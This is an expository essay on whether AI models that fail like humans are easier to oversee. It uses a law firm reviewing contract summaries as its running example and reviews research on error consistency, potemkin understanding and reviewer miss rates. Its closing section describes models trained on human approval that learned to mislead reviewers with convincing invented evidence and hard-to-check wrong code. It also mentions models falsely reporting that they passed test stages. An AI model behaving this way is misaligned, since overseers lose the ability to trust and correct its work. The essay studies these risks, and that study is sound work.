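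Some researchers have compared effort instead of errors. Reasoning models write out working before they answer, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) they use can indicate effort, as response time does for people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models wrote more on items that took people longer, even after adjusting for item length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for content moderation dilemmas. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found no general correspondence, although one model, o4-mini, did use more tokens where people took longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found that changing the amount of reasoning allowed did not change how closely their effort followed people's.

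A reviewer might decide to check a summary because the model's working was unusually long. These studies do not establish that this would help, since a model can also work at length on answers it gets right and answer quickly when it is wrong.

### The human generalization function

Reviewers predict a model's failures from examples of its work as well as from the difficulty of the task. Someone who sees the model handle a lease correctly forms a view of how well it will handle supply contracts, though perhaps not Japanese poetry. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function, meaning a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, given how it answered another.

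They collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two collections of test questions for models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates, and it predicted that seeing a failure would do this more often than seeing a success.

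These beliefs determine what people use a model for, so a more capable model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. Users of the first model soon learn to ask it only arithmetic questions, so its answers are always right. Users of the second see it succeed at multivariable calculus and trust it with all of mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

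Real models produced failures of this kind. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question about what share of extra income people spend, which made respondents more confident that it would evaluate an arithmetic expression correctly, but it got the expression wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football puzzle but failed an almost identical puzzle.

To see whether this happens more often with capable models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about each one matched its successes and failures. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for the weakest, Alpaca. This weighting suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely than not to succeed. For a user who requires 99 per cent confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. With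 that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca.

The reversal is small. With wrong answers weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely reflects how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people would have given each of them a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail. A gap of about 0.01, estimated from 500 pairs of questions and from BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The scores are better evidence that people were bad at foreseeing failures in every model tested. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and each participant judged from a single example, much less than a reviewer sees in a week.

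*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematics alone. In its model, a worker divides limited time among projects that an AI helps with. As the AI improves, the worker can reasonably spend less effort on each project and finish more of them. A worker who overestimates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range a larger AI then lowers total output. A worker who underestimates it still gains from a better AI, but more slowly. Overestimation could therefore cancel the benefit of a more capable model, though experiments are needed to show how often it does.

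### Forecasting from a model's record

A model can be predictable without resembling a person, just as a pocket calculator is. But its successes and failures must follow regular patterns, and the overseer must know what those patterns are.

Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, looked for such patterns directly with Pacchiardi and other colleagues in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The researchers wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding other minds. A language model rated each of 16,108 test questions on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and worked out the level of demand each model could meet on each scale.

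The forecast comes from comparing the two profiles. Suppose the contract model can handle logical reasoning up to level 2 and legal knowledge up to level 4. It will probably misread a clause that needs level 4 reasoning, even if the clause needs only level 1 knowledge. Predictors that used these ratings were more accurate at predicting success on individual questions than predictors trained on the text alone, especially on tasks they had not seen before.

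Two of the scales measure features that a reviewer might overlook. One is how unusual a question is, because a model may succeed on a familiar question by having memorised it. The other is volume. Each of ten simple additions is as easy as one alone, but a model is more likely to make at least one error across all ten. For the same reason, a model could fail on a lease with forty plain clauses even though no single clause looks difficult.

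The scales draw a good deal on human psychology, so this method still uses human concepts. Unlike projection, it measures each model's level on each scale instead of assuming a human level. The evidence comes from benchmark questions and models from early 2025, so a firm would have to confirm that the ratings work on its own contracts.

### Testing the overseer's forecasts

A firm can find out whether its reviewers predict well by having them write down forecasts before they see the model's work. For each new contract, the reviewer states the probability that the summary will be correct. Somebody else then checks the summary against the contract, and the firm calculates the Brier score, which is the mean squared forecast error:

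Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct summary and 0 for an incorrect one, and lower scores are better. If a reviewer forecasts a probability f of success for cases on which the model succeeds at rate p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the cases are, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast.

Suppose half the contracts look easy to a reviewer and half look hard, and she forecasts 95 per cent success on the easy ones and 65 per cent on the hard ones. These forecasts average 80 per cent, in a pattern much like the one Dreyfuss and Raux observed. A colleague who ignores difficulty forecasts 80 per cent for every contract.

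| | Model succeeds on 95% of easy and 65% of hard contracts | Model succeeds on 80% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer forecasts 95% and 65% | 0.1375 | 0.1825 |
| Colleague forecasts 80% throughout | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |

Projection improves on the constant forecast by 0.0225 when the model shares the human pattern, and does worse by the same amount when difficulty makes no difference to the model. Between these extremes, the reviewer's forecasts beat the constant one if the model's true gap between easy and hard contracts is more than half the forecast gap, which here means more than 15 percentage points. Partial likeness can therefore be useful, but a reviewer who overestimates it can do worse than one who ignores difficulty.

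These differences matter a great deal if the firm uses the forecasts to decide what to read. Suppose the model summarizes 100 easy and 100 hard contracts and gets a total of 40 summaries wrong. If it shares the human pattern, a reviewer who reads only the hard half will come across 35 of the errors. If difficulty makes no difference, the reviewer will come across 20, the same as by reading half the contracts at random.

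The constant forecast should come from the model's earlier success rate, not from the contracts in the test. The firm would need about 220 contracts to have a four-in-five chance of telling the two sets of forecasts in the table apart at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. When the model is right 99 per cent of the time, a constant forecast of 99 per cent scores 0.0099, which leaves almost no room for a skilled reviewer to do better. The share of errors that falls among the contracts the reviewer would have chosen to read is then more informative, although collecting the errors takes many contracts. The firm has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a good score shows only that the reviewer could predict the old model.

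Reviewers' confidence cannot replace this test. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiments, participants rated human-like aids as more predictable, but such ratings don't measure how accurately people can forecast failures. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants got the average almost exactly right but were wrong about which problems the model would fail. Being right about the average could easily have persuaded them that they understood the model. In the table, the reviewers who score 0.1375 and 0.1825 made the same forecasts for the same reasons, and would have felt equally sure of them.

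## When exams written for people are valid for models

Before trusting a new paralegal with a client's contracts, a supervisor might ask what a time-bar clause is (it ends the right to claim after a deadline), watch the paralegal read one or two, and assume that the rest will go well without testing them on hundreds of contracts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) work out when the same shortcut is safe for a model. They give the most formal argument that human-like failure helps oversight. An exam for people can be short because they misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, and the exam is valid for models if they misunderstand it in those ways too.

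### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting examples. "Haiku" is a concept, whereas Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is only a fact, with no rule to apply to new cases. An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels every relevant string of text, whether a proposed definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0):

f: X → {0, 1}

X is the set of relevant strings, and f* is the one correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. Every interpretation in F_h except f* is a human misunderstanding.

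A keystone set is a small set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. Formally, it is a minimal set of strings S for which:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines will do.

| | Correct | "5-8-5" | "Any three short lines" | Non-human |
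|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | valid | invalid | invalid | valid |
| A poem of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| A poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | invalid | valid | valid | invalid |
| A poem of 4, 7 and 5 syllables | invalid | invalid | valid | valid |

A question about the definition identifies both groups, so it is a keystone set on its own. But the interpretation in the last column, which by assumption no person holds, gives the right answer to that question and mislabels only one of the three poems, the one whose first line is a syllable short. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, when a model matches f* on the whole keystone set but has a different interpretation. Each string that the model mislabels is a potemkin.

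GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku but failed to complete one that was missing only the four syllables before "man" in the first line. It also explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

### The condition on models

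Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are valid for models when F_l, the set of interpretations models can have, equals F_h, the set humans can have. This condition is stronger than necessary, because F_l only needs to be contained in F_h. Any model interpretation that passes the keystone set is then also a human interpretation, and by definition the only human interpretation that passes is the correct one, f*. The test would therefore still be valid for a model that could never believe a haiku has a 5-8-5 pattern.

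But containment is a demanding kind of likeness, because it covers every misunderstanding a model could have, however rare. A model could have high error consistency with people and still have one misunderstanding that no person shares. That would break the guarantee, though some exams would still be valid. In the haiku example, adding the 4-7-5 poem would expose the non-human interpretation. An evaluator can therefore fix an exam by adding questions, but has to find the right ones, a search that containment would have made unnecessary.

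Even without containment, a model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on other questions from the same source. People also infer that a paralegal who passes the exam can do the job, but a model's score doesn't support that inference about the model.

### Defining a concept and using it

To see how often that step fails, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They first asked each model to define each concept, and marked 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then asked the models to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly.

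The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half the classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled that error rate to make chance equal 1. The models actually misclassified about 28 per cent of examples. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in it average 0.55.)

The rates varied greatly with the subject. Averaging the seven models' published rates within each domain gives:

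| | Classifying (chance = 1) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and the hardest for generating, which suggests that the rates reflect the tasks as well as the models' grasp of the concepts. A typical generation task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that had a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing). A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong. For the biases, the models had to say whether a Reddit post showed, for instance, naive cynicism, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the models' errors there may only reflect ambiguous posts.

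A single definition is also a very short exam. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. Models met this standard for 19 per cent of the concepts they had defined correctly, and for 40 per cent when they were also required to have answered four other classification questions correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call the gain modest, but ten out of ten is a severe standard. If every question were equally hard, a 40 per cent chance of answering all ten correctly would correspond to about 91 per cent accuracy on each question, compared with about 85 per cent when only the definition was required.

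### Models that contradict themselves

A model might have a wrong but consistent idea of a concept, or no consistent idea at all. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each one fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. The study doubles this rate to give a score, which was 0.22 overall, 0.64 for GPT-4o and only 0.03 for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

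"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also describes an automated procedure that works for any subject. The model is given a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, so that approving everything will not earn a good score. The same model then grades the answers in new queries. Its verdict differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62.

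Mancoridis and colleagues describe this as a lower bound. If the grader rejects an answer that was meant to be right, either the answer or the grading is wrong, and the procedure misses any wrong answer that the grader accepts. But the bound holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. An arithmetic slip would also cause a mismatch, and so would a "subtle error" so slight that the answer was still correct.

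These contradictions are also a problem for the formal framework. An interpretation gives each string one fixed verdict, but GPT-4o in effect treated "out" and "soft" as a rhyme when writing the poem and as a non-rhyme when questioned, so no single interpretation describes both answers. Even a long exam in one format may therefore be weak evidence of how the model performs in another.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a language model's output comes from many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that the model may use different ones to explain a concept and to apply it. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit, but when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, as taught in school. On this view, GPT-4o's bad rhyme does not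 show that it lacked the concept, because the right mechanism may have been present but inactive or outweighed by others. Whether the mechanism was present matters to anyone trying to repair the model, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to decide whether to rely on the poem, since the poem does not rhyme in either case.

### Whether people do the same

The argument depends on the claim that no person would make these errors. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim only with selected examples and did not give the tasks to people. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the claim without adding human data.

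A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that students memorise definitions and standard problems all the time without being able to apply them. It offers no data either, and its author guesses that people would still do better than the models. The post also argues that doubling inflates the results, so it halves the rates for all three tasks. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates, so the error rates for generating and editing are about 40 per cent, not the 20 per cent the post gives.

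The objection about memorising doesn't refute the theorem, but it undermines its use in the experiment. If some people can recite the definition of a haiku and still misjudge poems, then F_h includes interpretations that pass the definition and fail elsewhere, so the definition is not a keystone set even for people. If a model fails in the same way, its failure is human-like and the exam is at fault.

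More direct evidence about containment comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids like those in LeGris and colleagues' study. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three models wrote down for these puzzles. Some rules fitted the examples but were not what the puzzle's designers intended. Models referred to objects much less often in these unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people did not. This suggests that models sometimes misunderstand in ways that people do not, although counting words is a rough way to compare rules.

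### Newer models

All the models in the original experiment are now obsolete. The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, on 400 grid puzzles. A solver normally only has to produce the right output for a new grid, but these models also had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

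The models produced the right output for 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Every model passed all five more often than its separate pass rates would predict if the tests were independent, because a model that passes one test on an easy puzzle tends to pass the others too.

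The extra tests changed which model looked better. Kimi scored lowest on the normal task, with 63 per cent against MiniMax's 73, but passed all five extra tests almost twice as often as MiniMax. A firm choosing between the two on the normal task score could have picked the model with the weaker grasp of the rules.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but answered another test wrongly, its answer matched the program only 21 per cent of the time. A wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so this figure is less informative than it seems. But these cases show that newer models can still state a rule correctly and then break it. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time, but they wrote a correct program for at most a quarter of the puzzles. Many of the failures were therefore ordinary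 failures to find the rule, which an examiner would notice at once.

The study has no proper human comparison. The team checked that at least one member could solve each new puzzle, but did not measure how often people who solve a puzzle fail the other tests. The researchers also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort, so more effort might narrow the gap.

Other recent results depend heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models identify what a character knows with how well they use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on one benchmark and was at most 8.5 on another. On a third, one model did better on the applied questions. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), 15 of 16 models that process both images and text applied a rule almost perfectly once told it,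 but many of them had trouble inferring it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used an invented law under which four very different quantities decay at the same rate. Three frontier models made five attempts each, and none of the 15 passed every stage. Typically, a model named the decay correctly and then calculated with ordinary physics. A student could easily make the same mistake, so it is unclear whether this is a potemkin.

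### Testing without assuming likeness

Unless a firm has shown that its model misunderstands contracts only in the ways people do, it can't conclude from a correct explanation of a time-bar clause that the model can apply the concept on the job. The firm should also test the model on the tasks the job requires, by having it summarise real contracts with such clauses, say whether a client who reported a defect on day 20 of a 30-day reporting period can still claim, and redraft a clause so that late reports also count.

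The number of contracts the firm must test depends on how often the misunderstanding causes a failure. If it affects a share r of the relevant contracts, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all miss it is (1 − r)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the firm needs 29 contracts if r is 10 per cent and 299 if r is 1 per cent. Testing 20 types of clause with an r of 10 per cent therefore takes 580 readings, compared with perhaps 20 questions for a paralegal. Knowing that the model fails as people do would save roughly the difference. But showing this also takes extensive testing, so it saves work only if evidence about some types of clause carries over to others.

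The firm should spread these cases over different uses and repeat each use with fresh contracts. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tried ten new versions of the tests on each. The model failed at least once on 15 puzzles, usually within the first two versions. Running five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for running one kind of test five times. That advantage almost vanished without the test in which the model invents a pair, so the evidence for variety over repetition is weak. Checking the model's programs on thousands more grids never changed the result, which suggests further questions about the definition would be wasted effort.

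Consistency tests are easy to run because they need no answer key. The firm can give the model its own summary in a new session, without the contract, and ask whether the client who reported on day 20 can claim. It then asks the same question with only the contract. If the summary has dropped the second "not", the answers should differ, and at least one must be wrong. But if the model misreads the clause both times, the answers will agree. o3-mini almost never contradicted its own examples, yet it had a potemkin rate of 0.66 on the automated procedure, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. One possible reason is that models choose easy examples, as Beger and colleagues often observed. Asking the model whether it has understood is no substitute, since the models in the physics experiment often reported passing stages they had failed.

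The firm should also give the application questions to a few paralegals who can define the clause. None of these researchers tested a comparable group of people. If the paralegals fail the same questions, the definition was never a keystone set, because people can give it without understanding the clause, and the firm has been relying on an exam that is too short for its own staff.

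## Catching errors that reviewers would make themselves

No test of practical length will reveal every way the contract model can fail, so the firm also has to review the model's work. Two things determine how many errors still reach clients:

errors that pass review = model error rate × chance that the reviewer misses an error, given that there is one

If the model gets 10 per cent of its summaries wrong and the reviewer misses 30 per cent of those, 3 summaries in every 100 go out with an error. A human-like model may make no more errors than an alien one, but its reviewer tends to miss a larger share of them, because more of them are shared errors, which the reviewer would also have made. A lawyer who would have overlooked the second "not" when writing the summary can easily overlook it when checking one.

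Reviewers miss errors in two ways. Some would have got the case wrong themselves, and others would have got it right but give way when they see the model's answer. If q is the share who would have been wrong, and s is the share of the rest who give way, then for a yes-or-no question:

chance of a miss = q + (1 − q) × s

Failing on the same cases as people raises q. Whether likeness also raises s is a matter for experiment.

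When a question has several possible answers, a reviewer who would get it wrong can still catch the model's error if their wrong answers differ. In the earlier example of 100 clauses, the paralegal and the model got the same five wrong but gave the same wrong answer on only four. If the paralegal writes down an answer before looking at the model's, the fifth clause shows up as a disagreement, and somebody will look at it again. A paralegal who reads the model's answer first may accept all five.

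### Bad advice from human-like aids

The experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues give the most direct evidence on whether people defer to an aid. To find out which cases people get wrong, the researchers first had 305 people judge 50 cases each in one of the three tasks (ages, reoffending and speed dates). They then made three kinds of aid by reversing some of the correct answers. The human-like aids were wrong on the cases people found hardest, the anti-human-like aids on the cases people found easiest, and the third kind on a random selection. Each kind had two versions, one as accurate as the first group's majority vote (60 to 76 per cent, depending on the task) and one with a fixed accuracy of 84 per cent.

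Another 596 people used the aids. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could notice where the aid went wrong. For the next 25 they got no feedback, but they earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. They rated the human-like aids about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones.

| | Human-like | Random | Anti-human-like |
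|---|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Person switched when contradicted | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |

The last two rows come from adding up the coefficients in the published regression. An aid's likeness to humans did not help people tell good advice from bad. The gap between the two rows was narrowest for the human-like aids, at about 13 percentage points, compared with 16 for the random aids and more than 23 for the anti-human-like ones.

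The two kinds of aid gave their bad advice on different cases, so the difference between 34 and 12 per cent may not be due to misplaced trust alone. No aid was wrong on more than 40 per cent of cases, so the hardest cases, where the human-like aids failed, never overlapped with the easiest ones, where the anti-human-like aids failed. People who get a hard case right may only have guessed, and they will give up that answer more readily than one that seems obvious. The regression allows for some cases attracting more switching than others, but there was no case on which both kinds of aid gave the same bad advice. A cleaner experiment would let people get to know one aid or the other, and then give everyone the same wrong advice on the same new cases.

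The reason reviewers miss errors affects the remedy, but not how many errors get through, as long as the model keeps failing on the same kinds of case. If reviewers trust the model too much because it seems familiar, a warning might help. If the cases are hard, the firm needs better reviewers.

The 34 per cent also covers only people who started with the right answer. Those who started with the same wrong answer as the aid had no reason to reconsider, and people changed their answer less than 2 per cent of the time after a human-like aid agreed with them. The less accurate human-like aids were wrong on exactly the cases that most of the first group had got wrong, so q was about a half or more. With an s of 0.34, the chance of a miss is at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.34, or roughly two in three. For the anti-human-like aids, if one person in ten gets an easy case wrong unaided, the chance is 0.1 +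 0.9 × 0.12, or about one in five.

### Complementary errors

Some designers want aids whose errors complement human ones, which raises the best possible result but also lowers the worst. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. If they fail on the same 20, the final score is 80 no matter whose answers are used. If they fail on different cases, a person who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would score 100, and one who always picked the wrong answer would score 60.

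Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people came closer to the best possible result with the human-like aids. But the anti-human-like aids had a slight overall advantage because they corrected mistakes that the human-like aids could only confirm.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that knowing when to defer is not enough to make people more accurate either. They asked 72 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age and occupation. People got 65 per cent right on their own, and a model got 75 per cent. Some participants saw how confident the model was about each case. They followed it more often when it was confident, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who had not seen its confidence.

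Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases difficult, so people could not improve on the model's answers when it was unsure, and usually agreed with it already when it was confident. This is still a conjecture, because the researchers did not vary how much the errors overlapped, and each of the eight conditions had only nine people. In half of the conditions, participants also knew the person's marital status, which the model was not given, but even this made no significant difference. By the same reasoning, a firm that sends its paralegals only the summaries the model was unsure about will gain little if paralegals misread the same contracts.

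### When the firm can read everything, and when it cannot

An invented example combines the two factors. A firm has 1,000 summaries, of which 300 concern contracts that people find hard. The model gets 100 of the summaries wrong. Reviewers miss 60 per cent of the errors in hard summaries and 10 per cent of those in easy ones. If the model is human-like, 80 of its errors are in the hard summaries and 20 in the easy ones. If it is alien, 20 are in the hard summaries and 80 in the easy ones.

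| What the firm reviews | Human-like errors that pass | Alien errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 summaries | 50 | 20 |
| The best choice of 300 | 68 | 69 |
| The best choice of 300, read by an expert | 44 | 69 |
| 300 chosen at random | 85 | 76 |

When reviewers read everything, the firm gains nothing from knowing where the errors are, so only the number of errors the reviewers miss matters. They miss 48 of the human-like model's errors in hard summaries and 2 in easy ones, compared with 12 and 8 of the alien model's.

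When reviewers can read only 300 summaries, the concentration of errors also matters. For the human-like model, they do best to read the 300 hard summaries. These contain 80 errors, more than one for every four summaries, and the reviewers catch 32. For the alien model, they do best to read 300 of the 700 easy summaries. Those 300 contain about 34 errors, or one for every nine summaries, and the reviewers catch 31. The human-like errors are easier to find because they are more concentrated, but they are harder to recognise, and with these numbers the two effects almost cancel out.

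The expert misses only 30 per cent of the errors in hard summaries but is no better than anyone else on easy ones. The expert catches 56 of the 80 human-like errors by reading the hard summaries. The alien errors are mostly in easy summaries, so 69 of them still pass.

Which model is safer therefore depends on how many summaries are reviewed. When ordinary reviewers start with the most productive summaries, the human-like model lets fewer errors through only if they read fewer than about 315 of the 1,000. With the expert, that threshold rises to about 626. If the expert reads all 1,000, the alien model lets 14 errors through and the human-like model 26.

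All of this assumes that the firm knows what kind of model it has. If it chooses the 300 summaries at random, the human-like model loses its advantage, because the firm isn't using the pattern in the model's errors. The firm does even worse if it wrongly assumes that an alien model finds the same contracts hard as people do. It then reads the 300 hard summaries, catches 8 errors and lets 92 through. The comparison also treats every error as equally harmful, and it assumes that a reviewer's chance of missing an error depends on the contract and not on the kind of error.

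### Things left out and things made up

The kind of error matters too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short scenario, together with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its reasoning. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

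| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Something left out | 39.4% |
| Something contradictory | 69.0% |
| Something made up | 66.3% |

Since 15.5 per cent of participants reported an error where there was none, some of the reports of flawed reasoning were probably also correct by chance. The omissions barely lowered participants' agreement with the verdict, and they were the most common type of error in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. Confident wording cut participants' odds of reporting an error by nearly 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust stayed about the same.

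A summary that leaves out an exception resembles the first kind of flaw, and one that invents a guarantor resembles the third. The difference in detection suggests that the invented guarantor is easier to catch, but a third of participants failed to report a made-up detail even though they had the picture and text in front of them and the researchers had asked about errors. An alien error is easy to spot only for someone who compares the summary with the lease, so a client who reads the summary alone can't tell that Harwell Holdings doesn't belong there.

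Park and colleagues did not measure which of these errors people tend to make themselves, so their results concern how visible an error is rather than how human-like it is. People do leave things out, and an omission gives the reviewer nothing to look at. Mistakes are also unusually hard to find in moral scenarios, because there is no agreed answer to check the reasoning against.

### Models that learn what reviewers approve

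A reviewer can also miss more errors because the model has learned from training what reviewers like. This can happen even if the model shares no human weakness, since it could predict exactly what people overlook and still detect all of it.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, warn that audits of AI systems more advanced than today's will be less independent if the systems contain human models. A human model is a system's representation of how people think or judge, such as an accurate prediction of which proposals people will approve. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city. The engineers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive arguments. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, the design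 may look good for that reason instead. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark reveals less about what the student knows.

Suppose 10 per cent of summaries are wrong and the reviewer approves 95 per cent of the right ones. If the reviewer also approves 10 per cent of the wrong ones, about one in 86 approved summaries contains an error. If the reviewer approves 60 per cent of the wrong ones, about one in 15 does.

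Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models would not fully solve the problem. Developers who keep reworking a system to remove the flaws they can see will gradually favour designs with flaws they can't see. They think this pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges directly. They also accept that it is hard to specify useful tasks for a system that knows nothing about people. A contract model could hardly avoid knowing about people, since it learns from human writing and writes for human readers. But the firm can at least avoid using the same judgements to train the model and to check it. If client ratings helped to train the model, client satisfaction is poor evidence that its summaries are accurate.

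*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on real reviewers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. One small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the passages, the researchers rewarded outputs that scored well with one of two automatic raters they had trained on human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

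They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The chance that reviewers approved a wrong output, which is the second factor in the formula, rose sharply.

| | Before training | After training |
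|---|---|---|
| Passages, rater specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general rater | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers did not seem to make less effort. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. But they tended to begin by looking for familiar slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. In the passage task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

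A rise in the miss rate is not harmful in itself. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80 of them. If training removes 60 of those 80, reviewers miss 20 of the remaining 40, so their miss rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though the same number of errors pass. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the number of errors did not fall in this way, so more got through.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic raters did not see the passages, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right. The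 program had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general rater, a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they restored the missing-information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as the reward rose, which is what had happened in the original setup. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or rerun the programming experiment. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal practice.

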